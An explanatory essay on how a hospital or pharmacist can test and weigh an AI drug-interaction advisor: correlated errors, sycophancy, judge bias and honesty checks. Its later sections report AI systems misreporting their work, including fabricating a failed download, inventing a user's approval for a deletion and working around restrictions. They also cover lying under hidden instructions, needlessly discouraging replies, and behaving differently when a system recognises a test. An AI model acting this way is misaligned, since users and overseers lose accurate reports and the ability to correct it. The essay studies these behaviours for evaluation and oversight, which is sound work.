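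Readers of the final answer see even less. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, the pharmacist would usually not learn of the hint unless the vendor showed her the working.

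Planted hints test only for influences that the researcher has thought of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of mistakes that models make without any hint. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong about the range of a short piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". When the researchers' software renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. An AI agent planned and ran the whole investigation. Such investigations typically cost one or two dollars.

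A hospital can do the same with its advisor because it only needs to be able to ask questions. Suppose its specialists know that two drugs are dangerous together, and the advisor calls the combination safe in 2 of 20 new conversations. When the question adds that a senior consultant has already approved the combination, the advisor calls it safe in 11 of 20. If the explanations in those 11 conversations discuss only pharmacology, they leave out the consultant's approval, which influenced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that explanations can vary from run to run just as answers do, so the hospital needs to repeat each question.

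Another test is to change the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes accordingly, as it should if those factors were decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes this test.

The hospital learns more when the advisor fails such a test than when it passes. Suppose the advisor says that it looks at how drugs leave the body, and its answers change just as this would imply. It might work that way, or it might have memorized an interaction table compiled that way, and its answers would look the same. Karvonen and colleagues say that many of their own explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, even though experiments support them. The pharmacist can't yet expect the developer to settle the matter either, since three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help predict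 the effects of the researchers' edits.

How much this matters depends on what other evidence she has. If several good studies show that a pair of drugs is safe, she doesn't need to know whether the advisor relied on them. If there are no such studies, she would want to know whether it reasoned from pharmacology or had merely learned that nobody has reported harm, but in that case she can't find out.

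### How explanations affect the people who read them

Even an accurate explanation can do harm if people read it instead of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to fact-check eight claims each with the help of an AI system. The screen showed the system's verdict and level of certainty, and participants could click to open the two documents it had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

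Participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information in every condition, whether the system was right or wrong. Those who saw an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Participants who reported less trust in the system tended to rely more on the documents and less on its explanations.

The documents in this experiment were one click away, on the same screen. When sources are links to other websites, people often don't open them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time. A hospital choosing between products should therefore prefer one that shows the relevant passage beside the answer.

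In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how much people trust wrong answers when the explanations are written to persuade. More than 200 people reported nearly as much trust in these answers as in correct answers with ordinary explanations. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. People were more easily misled on harder questions, and more easily misled in fact-heavy fields such as medicine than in mathematics or law.

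The researchers had the misleading explanations written on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary system produces them. But an ordinary system can also attach a confident, well-referenced explanation to a wrong answer. The pharmacist knows more about drugs than most of the participants did, but she is asking about a hard case because she doesn't know the answer. It would be sensible for her to read the cited passages before the explanation.

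### Asking a system when its answer would be wrong

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that an AI system should present its claims in a form that lets others prove them wrong. On request, it would supply an audit trail covering the evidence, the tools it used and how it weighed conflicting sources. It would also state the conditions under which its conclusion "would no longer hold". The researchers compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

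For the pharmacist, "safe as long as the kidneys filter at least 30 ml a minute" would be a far better answer than "safe". She could read it as a claim about the drugs, which she can check against the manufacturer's prescribing information, or as a claim that the system would answer differently for a patient whose kidneys filter less than that.

There is some evidence that systems are bad at the second kind of claim. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions, then asked each model to change the case so that it would have predicted the opposite. They tested each changed case on the same model in a new conversation. On data about people's incomes, the changes worked 97% of the time on average, but they were often much larger than necessary. On house prices, OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it predict a price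 above $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it described the largest house the data allowed. This is like saying that a drug would be unsafe if the patient's kidneys had stopped working. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would be enough, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a vendor should have to show this.

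Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on advances in the study of models' internals, and that detailed explanations can give people misplaced confidence. The parts about how the system weighed its evidence need those advances, because at present they would only be more of the system's stated reasons. The failure conditions are useful now, because people can test them without trusting the system's account of itself. They need to be specific, since "unless the patient has an unusual reaction" would fit any drug.

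The pharmacist can ask about the same patient with filtration rates of 35 and 25, in 20 new conversations each. If the advisor still calls the combination safe in 14 of the 20 conversations at 25, it isn't following the limit it stated. That limit could still be correct, so she also looks it up. If the limit in the prescribing information is 50, she has found a mistake she couldn't have found if the advisor had only answered "safe".

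## Comparing the answer with other experts and other AI systems

Walton's consistency question is whether other experts agree. The pharmacist can check the answer with a colleague, a reference work or a second AI system without knowing how the advisor works internally, and asking another AI takes about a minute. Agreement supports the advisor's answer only to the extent that the other source is unlikely to make the same mistake.

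### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is at all reliable, a novice learns something from hearing his opinion. She learns nothing more from hearing it repeated by one follower or a thousand, although each follower is right exactly as often as the guru.

He proves this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of getting some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The larger the ratio, the more the evidence supports the claim. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. The ratio for their joint opinion is the ratio for X's opinion alone, multiplied by

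P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether or not H is true, so this fraction is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree when H is true. Y could achieve this by investigating separately or by checking X's reasons for flaws.

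Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at predicting the weather themselves but still able to tell which meteorologists are reliable. If they repeat it because they know her record, their agreement is a reason to trust her. Jennifer Lackey raised a similar objection in 2013, pointing out that someone may check a source's reliability before copying from it.

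Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies to Lackey by asking what an onlooker could have predicted. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers in a logic exam because he has checked her record and found it good. An onlooker who didn't know the result of his check learns something when he copies her. An onlooker who already knew that he trusts her could have predicted that he would write whatever she wrote, so his agreement on this question adds nothing. His good opinion of Beth does support her answer, but it would do so even if he missed the exam. This seems to answer Coady too. Suppose a hospital committee approved the advisor after assessing it last year. The pharmacist can count the approval once, as a reason to trust the advisor. Doctors who repeat the advisor's answers because of the approval give the pharmacist no further reason.

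Barnett also shows that opinions can depend on each other without any copying. In one example, Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says "female" and the millions say "male", an onlooker should treat this as one method against another and consider the two answers equally likely. Similarly, if two AI products run on the same underlying model, someone who consults both has mostly consulted that model twice, even if the companies behind the products have never been in contact.

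Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may presume experts form their views independently unless we have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often learn from the same third parties. The presumption is even harder to defend for AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, notes that all the major language models learn from large parts of the same public internet, and that training on human ratings may give them similar tendencies.

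### How many opinions a group is worth

Most sources are neither fully independent nor mere repeaters. Error correlation, written r, measures how far two advisors tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 for no tendency to 1 for always. If a group has n advisors and r is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance of the error by n, because individual mistakes tend to cancel. Shared mistakes don't cancel, and they make the variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if the opinions were independent. The group's average is then only as precise as that of a smaller, independent group. The size of that smaller group can never exceed 1/r, so when r is 0.5, even a thousand advisors give a less precise average than two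 independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses, using pairs with a known preferred response. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent opinions. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten open-weight judges (five smaller models, each with two prompt styles) had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent opinions.

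The effective number does not measure how good the opinions are. On the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93% of the time, while that of the ten open-weight judges was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong. A hospital that chose its advisors by effective number alone would pick the less accurate open-weight group, because its effective number is higher.

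Some of the 0.56 may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, good judges will appear to err together on those items, because the key marks their correct answers wrong. Two judges who otherwise made independent mistakes on 4% of the items would then show a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the figure for the open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would make little difference. A hospital should therefore measure the correlation on cases that its own specialists have checked carefully.

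Shared errors can also make a vendor's evidence look stronger than it is. If ten AI judges compare two advisors on 100 questions, the vendor may report 1,000 votes. Hossain and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on many samples of 100 items. For one type of item, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each item once found one in 52%. For mathematics items, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

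### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

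One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A hospital considering two products could therefore test both on questions with known answers. If they give the same wrong answers, they may well share a model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began from the problem that accurate models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. An existing measure corrects for this:

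similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the results of those two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

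They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate, to be right only 67% of the time. These models are old, but the pharmacist should still be wary of asking another AI whether the advisor's explanation is correct, since the other AI may favor reasoning like its own.

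Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, as the Colombian law test shows. On its multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the models were weak, scoring as low as 0.577, but that alone doesn't explain the result. If 15 voters with this group's average accuracy, about 75%, answered independently, their majority would be correct on about 98% of questions.

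Manrique and colleagues add that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers even though voting can't recover them. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include a right answer on 98.7% of questions.

### What another "safe" is worth

Suppose the pharmacist checks her pair with a second AI, which also labels it safe. On the hospital's 200 test pairs, both this AI and the advisor labeled 18% of the unsafe pairs and 98% of the safe pairs as safe.

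The danger is what Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call false agreement, in which two sources accept the same false claim. If p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each source accepts, the share that both accept is

p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The term before the plus sign is the overlap expected by chance, and the term after it is the extra overlap from shared errors. The calculation below uses r = 0.56, the value for the three frontier judges.

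1. Both systems call an unsafe pair safe in 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.56 × 0.18 × 0.82 of cases, or 11.5%.
2. Both call a safe pair safe in 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.56 × 0.98 × 0.02 of cases, or 97.1%.
3. A quarter of the test pairs are unsafe. So 2.9% of all pairs are unsafe ones that both systems clear, and 72.9% are safe ones that both clear.
4. When both say "safe", the chance that the pair is unsafe is 2.9 / (2.9 + 72.9), or 3.8%.

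The advisor's answer alone left a risk of 5.8%. The table shows how much that risk falls when a second source also answers "safe", comparing sources that are equally accurate but differ in how many errors they share with the advisor.

| Second source | r | Chance that it also misses an unsafe pair the advisor missed | Risk after two "safe" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who repeats the advisor | 1 | 100% | 5.8% |
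| An AI that errs like the three frontier judges | 0.56 | 64% | 3.8% |
| A human | 0.1 | 26% | 1.6% |
| A fully independent source | 0 | 18% | 1.1% |

The value of 0.1 for a human is an assumption, taken from the low end of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro cites for pairs of human forecasters. At 0.3, the remaining risk would be 2.6%. Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The real difference between AI systems and humans may therefore be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

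### Choosing the other source

Checking an answer with a model from a different family, meaning another developer's line of models, may do little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

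The benefit is so small because lowering r in the formula does not reduce the chance overlap, and because a model from another family may also be less accurate. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was much lower, at 0.07, but the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

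The accuracy of the other source sets a limit on false agreement, because two sources can't both miss more unsafe pairs than the better one misses alone. Suppose the hospital's existing interaction software misses one unsafe pair in 50 and clears safe pairs as often as the advisor does. If both say "safe", the risk is about 0.7%, even if the advisor misses every pair that the software misses. This is better than a fully independent AI with the advisor's error rates could offer. (Nearly all of the credit belongs to the software, which would leave about the same risk without the advisor.)

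A hospital can measure the overlap by giving both systems the same test. If each misses 9 of the 50 unsafe pairs, they would be expected to share one or two misses if their errors were independent, and about six if the errors had a correlation of 0.56. Such small counts give only a rough estimate, but they are enough to spot a second AI that does little more than repeat the first.

### Asking for a claim and its opposite

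That test requires known answers, which the hospital won't have for most of the pairs its staff ask about. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that works without known answers.

1. Write two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "A and B have a clinically important interaction" and "A and B have no clinically important interaction".
2. Ask both systems whether each statement is true, using a new conversation every time.
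3. Count the cases in which both systems accept both statements.

A system that accepts both statements has contradicted itself and must be wrong about one of them. If both systems accept both statements, the hospital can be sure that they have accepted the same false statement, even without knowing which one it is.

Suppose the hospital tries this on 100 drug pairs. Both systems accept the false statement for ten pairs, and for six of those they both accept the true statement too. The check detects those six, so the hospital knows that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. For the other four pairs, both systems accept the false statement and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. The check can't detect a shared flip, because two systems that are consistently wrong give the same pattern of answers as two that are consistently right. More questions of this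 kind wouldn't help, since the answers don't indicate which statement is true.

The errors that most concern the pharmacist are likely to be those where both systems mistake the false answer for the true one. If both have learned only that nobody has reported harm from a rare drug combination, they will accept "no interaction" and reject "interaction" every time, even if the drugs do interact.

When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own answers and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the set of claims. A system that has learned to answer opposites consistently will rarely contradict itself, however often it is wrong. Finding no contradictions is therefore little reason to trust a pair of systems, though finding some is a good reason to distrust them. The statements must also be real opposites. A system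 that accepts both "safe at the usual dose" and "dangerous at high doses" has not contradicted itself, because both can be true.

### When the sources disagree

Now suppose the second AI says "not safe". That is stronger evidence than a "safe", because these systems raise a false alarm on only 2% of safe pairs but miss 18% of unsafe ones. With one answer of each kind, the chance that the pair is unsafe is about 72%, up from 25% before the pharmacist asked either system. Correlated errors make disagreements rarer but don't change this figure, provided the correlation is the same for safe and unsafe pairs.

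She also shouldn't ask a third AI to break the tie. Even if all three systems erred independently, two votes for "safe" and one for "not safe" would leave a 32% chance that the pair is unsafe, which is higher than when she started. A majority vote treats both kinds of error as equally likely, but these systems make one kind more often than the other.

Disagreement should make her hold the drug back and find out where the two answers part. The systems may have assumed different doses, or only one of them may have taken the patient's age into account. If they really do conflict, she can ask each for its evidence and look up whatever only one of them cites. A case report of harm, if it is real and concerns these two drugs, matters more than the number of systems on either side. (How much weight she should give to her own opinion is a separate question.)

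A low rate of disagreement between two systems is weak evidence that they are good. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the advisor and the second AI would disagree on about 9 of the hospital's 200 pairs, compared with about 21 if their errors were independent. A vendor could advertise the lower figure as 95% agreement with a leading model. But with correlated errors, the second AI would expose only about three of the advisor's nine misses, while an independent system would expose about seven.

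### When the human expert has asked the same AI

Apart from a fully independent source, the pharmacist's best option in the table was a human colleague, who reduced the risk to 1.6%. That figure assumes the colleague formed his own judgment. If he asked the same advisor and passed on its answer, he is one of the followers Goldman describes, and the risk is still 5.8%.

Often she won't know whether he judged for himself or adopted the advisor's answer. Suppose he adopts the advisor's answer for half of all pairs, regardless of whether it is right, and judges the rest for himself. When he says a pair is safe, a risk of about 3.8% remains, so his answer is no better as evidence than the second AI's. If he relies on a different AI instead, he passes on whatever errors it shares with the advisor.

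A colleague who has seen the advisor's answer can still help if he checks it critically. If he catches half of its mistakes and never rejects a correct answer, his approval reduces the risk that the answer is wrong from 5.8% to 3.0%. But Barnett points out that if a checker never changes an answer, his agreement is predictable and adds nothing. The pharmacist can ask her colleague how often he has overruled the advisor. If he has used it for a year and never overruled it, his approval is probably very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

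There is little evidence about how much human experts already echo AI systems. Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the AI models, but they also moved towards the true outcomes as more information came in. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. With so few questions, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had less reason to copy them than a busy doctor might have.

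The pharmacist can protect the value of her colleague's opinion by asking for it before she mentions what the advisor said, and by asking what he consulted. A hospital that requires two opinions on risky combinations can have its software record the colleague's verdict before showing him the advisor's. He could still ask an AI on his own phone, so she still needs to ask what he consulted.

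## Testing for bias, dishonesty and carelessness

Walton's trustworthiness question is about a source that could give the right answer but gives a wrong one. Its sub-questions are whether the source is biased, whether it is honest and whether it is conscientious. A colleague might know that two drugs interact but favor a manufacturer, lie, or skip the check he says he made. Outside tests are much better at detecting bias than dishonesty.

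An ordinary track record shows whether an advisor generally leans towards one answer. In the hospital's test of 200 drug pairs, the advisor called 18% of the dangerous pairs safe but only 2% of the safe pairs dangerous, so its errors lean towards "safe". The record doesn't show whether details that should be irrelevant, such as who is asking, also change its answers, so the hospital needs a paired test to check that.

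### Changing one thing that should not matter

1. Choose a feature that should make no difference to the answer, such as the user's opinion, a person's sex or the maker of a product.
2. Write many cases in two versions that differ only in that feature.
3. Put each version to the system in a new conversation.
4. Count the pairs in which the answers differ, and note the direction.
5. Submit some identical cases twice as well, to see how often answers change by chance.

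Suppose a letting agency wants to use an AI system to screen tenants. The agency takes 200 old applications and submits each one to the system twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

| | Woman accepted | Woman rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man accepted | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Man rejected | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The system accepted 120 men and 108 women. Because the men's and women's applications were the same, the agency can ignore the 176 pairs with matching answers and look at the other 24. Only the man was accepted in 18 of them, and only the woman in six. If sex made no difference, the two outcomes would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. With two separate groups of 200 people, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 120 to 108 more than 20% of the time. The bias is the net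 difference, 12 applications in 200, or six percentage points.

A name can also suggest age or class, so the agency should use many names for each sex. It should also check that the feature is irrelevant. The pharmacist could swap "man" and "woman" in her questions too, but only for drugs that both sexes process the same way.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures it by first keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly even when the options change places. The user then states a wrong opinion, and the researchers count how many answers flip. Without the first step, they would also count guesses, which change easily under any pressure. All three models in the study changed their answers more often when the user pressed the opinion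 over several rounds than when they stated it once. This gives the pharmacist another reason to start a new conversation after arguing with the advisor.

Challenging an AI's answer can change it, even if the challenger states no opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment on ten older models in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on classification tasks.

Some flips are improvements. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates "regressive" sycophancy, in which a right answer becomes wrong, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which a wrong answer becomes right. Suppose the pharmacist replies "are you sure?" to everything, and this overturns half of the advisor's wrong answers but only a tenth of its right ones. On the hospital's 200 pairs, it would correct six of the 12 mistakes but spoil about 19 of the 188 right answers, so accuracy would fall from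 94% to about 88%.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests go wrong, recommends testing for sycophancy by using questions with known answers, asking each question as users with opposite opinions, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. A polite reply that doesn't accept the user's false premise should not count as sycophantic.

Personal advice rarely has a known correct answer, so researchers compare AI systems with people instead. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding from this year that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than other people do, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

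Developers are trying to reduce sycophancy, but they can overcorrect. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often gives "wet blanket" responses, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A hospital should count unwarranted objections as well as unwarranted agreement, because a pharmacist who gets too many false warnings may start to ignore them.

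### Favoring its own work or somebody's product

A vendor may offer an AI judge's high marks as evidence for its advisor. The judge could be biased if it is the same model as the advisor or a closely related one.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared how each model ranked its own answer with how the other models ranked it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The researchers had hidden the models' names, and revealing them changed the size of the effect by only about 8%, so hiding authorship does little to prevent this bias.

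*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result when judges scored selections that models had made instead of text they had written. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. But judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, regardless of who had made them. The two studies are compatible if models mainly favor their own writing style, since a selection has little style to recognize. Labels seem to matter in some settings and not in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

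A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks wrong answers from an equally capable model. If the rates are 60% and 57%, only three points are self-preference, and the other 57 are poor judgment. Either fault makes it a bad judge, but switching to a judge from another developer would remove only the self-preference.

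Commercial bias is easier to test, because the tester can swap the products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examined whether twelve models would steer users towards sponsored products. A request of roughly two dozen words removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. According to the paper, educating users is not an answer in those cases.

A system can also favor some products even when it has no sponsor. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models tend to recommend well-known brands, and that sellers can shift the recommendations with authoritative language. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added irrelevant labels to the options that models chose between. Prestigious affiliations, such as a "Nobel Lab", reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by as much as 32.5%. On another task, sales claims like "Sold 50k+units" reduced accuracy by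 18.5 to 24.5% across all the models.

The hospital can swap manufacturers' names between generic drugs with the same ingredients and see whether the advisor's recommendations follow the names. If the vendor has ties to a drug company, that company's products are the obvious ones to test first.

### Biases that nobody thought of

A paired test finds only the bias it was designed to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the company had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, including asking for tips and putting chocolate in every recipe. Someone testing a recipe advisor for bias might well compare brands, prices and national cuisines, but would be unlikely to check for chocolate.

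Testing more features helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If the agency tests 40 features that make no difference and uses the common 5% threshold, about two will look like biases by chance. It should retest any apparent bias on new applications before acting on it. Staff can also read a sample of ordinary answers without a list of features to check, and look for anything that recurs for no good reason. An AI agent like the one Karvonen and colleagues used could do some of this reading. Neither method can show that no bias remains.

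### Checks that never happened

A conscientious pharmacist looks up recent warnings before she answers. A one-word answer from an AI advisor doesn't show whether it did the same. But if the advisor uses tools, the software around it can record what it did, and a user can compare that record with the advisor's own report.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an AI agent whose download tool has failed. The agent makes up the file's contents, saves them and announces success without reporting the failure, and a user who opens the file sees nothing wrong.

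The hospital can turn this into a test by asking the advisor to summarize 100 documents that it can't open. Any summary would be a fabrication, so the hospital doesn't need a specialist to identify one. If the advisor reports the problem all 100 times, then by the rule of three its fabrication rate in such cases is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Developers report that their newer models misbehave less often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed a task less often than the company's earlier models do. When Anthropic used Fable 5.1 internally, its monitoring caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user giving it. OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received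 about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies were assessing their own products, and the monitoring figures leave out any cases that went undetected.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, reports that two of OpenAI's 2025 models acted deceptively in some runs across 24 test environments, o3 in 5.12% and GPT-5 in 2.46%. In one test, the model had one tool for taking measurements and another for reporting them to an auditor, so the evaluators could check the reports against the readings. Apollo's rates can't be compared with Anthropic's much lower 0.01%, because Apollo used situations built to test for deception, while Anthropic monitored everyday work.

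We can't tell from the log whether the system invented the approval by mistake, confusing its own plan with the user's words, or whether something inside it represented the quotation as false when it wrote it.

### What would count as a lie

An advisor that calls a dangerous drug pair safe makes an error if everything it has learned points that way. It is dishonest, in the sense used here, if it says "safe" while its internal activity represents the pair as dangerous. This definition requires only that some state inside the system tracks whether a claim is true and affects its other behavior, so it doesn't need a theory of whether machines have beliefs.

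Outside testers can expose some dishonesty by asking a system for the same fact with and without pressure to answer falsely. If it names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but Sydney when its instructions favor Sydney, it knows the right answer and is giving a wrong one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows hidden instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. This matters to a hospital because the vendor writes those instructions and might prefer an advisor that doesn't alarm customers.

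The comparison doesn't catch a system that gives the same false answer both times. From outside, that looks like ordinary error.

### Why passing a test may prove little

A hospital might have bought either of two AI advisors. The first always states what it represents as true, while the second sometimes lies, but never when it thinks it is being tested. If the second recognizes every test, it will pass them all, just as the first would. A thousand passes are then equally likely with either advisor, so they give the hospital no more reason to believe its advisor is honest than it had before.

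In this strict form, the argument assumes perfect recognition. Suppose instead that the second advisor recognizes a share a of tests and lies in a share d of the cases that it takes for ordinary use. If the tests are independent and catch every lie, its chance of passing n of them is

(1 − (1 − a)d)ⁿ.

With d at 20% and 100 tests, the dishonest advisor's chance of a clean record is 13% if it recognizes nine tests in ten, and 82% if it recognizes 99 in 100. A clean record is therefore useful evidence in the first case, where it is about 7.5 times as likely from the honest advisor, but much weaker evidence in the second, where it is only 1.2 times as likely. Making tests realistic matters more than running many of them. This argument applies only to passes, since a lie caught in a test is evidence of dishonesty even if the system recognized the test.

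The pharmacist has an advantage over the people who test the advisor because her questions are real. The hospital can keep the advisor's everyday answers, wait until new research or patients' outcomes have settled some of them, and compare the error rate with the rate on test questions of similar difficulty. If the advisor was wrong on 6% of the test questions but 15% of the everyday ones, the hospital should stop relying on the test results until it can explain the gap. The gap wouldn't prove that the advisor lies, because the specialists may have misjudged the difficulty of the questions.

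### How often systems recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that someone is testing it, and newer models seem to have more of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for it inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit of the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

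A system can recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic used a tool that translates Claude's internal activity into text. In 16% of runs of one test for destructive actions, Anthropic found signs that Claude was aware of being tested, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations with users. This difference is a good reason to check everyday answers as well as test results.

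A system's awareness that it is being tested is harmless if it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Users therefore need to know how much its behavior changes. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the size nor the direction of the change. This objection seems right, because without that information nobody can say how far to discount the audit.

The effect of test awareness on a model's behavior is hard to measure. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often when it was aware of being tested, but no longer regards this correlation as clear evidence that the awareness prevented deception. One other possible explanation is that scenarios that look artificial may also offer less reason to deceive.

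### What audits find when the aim is known

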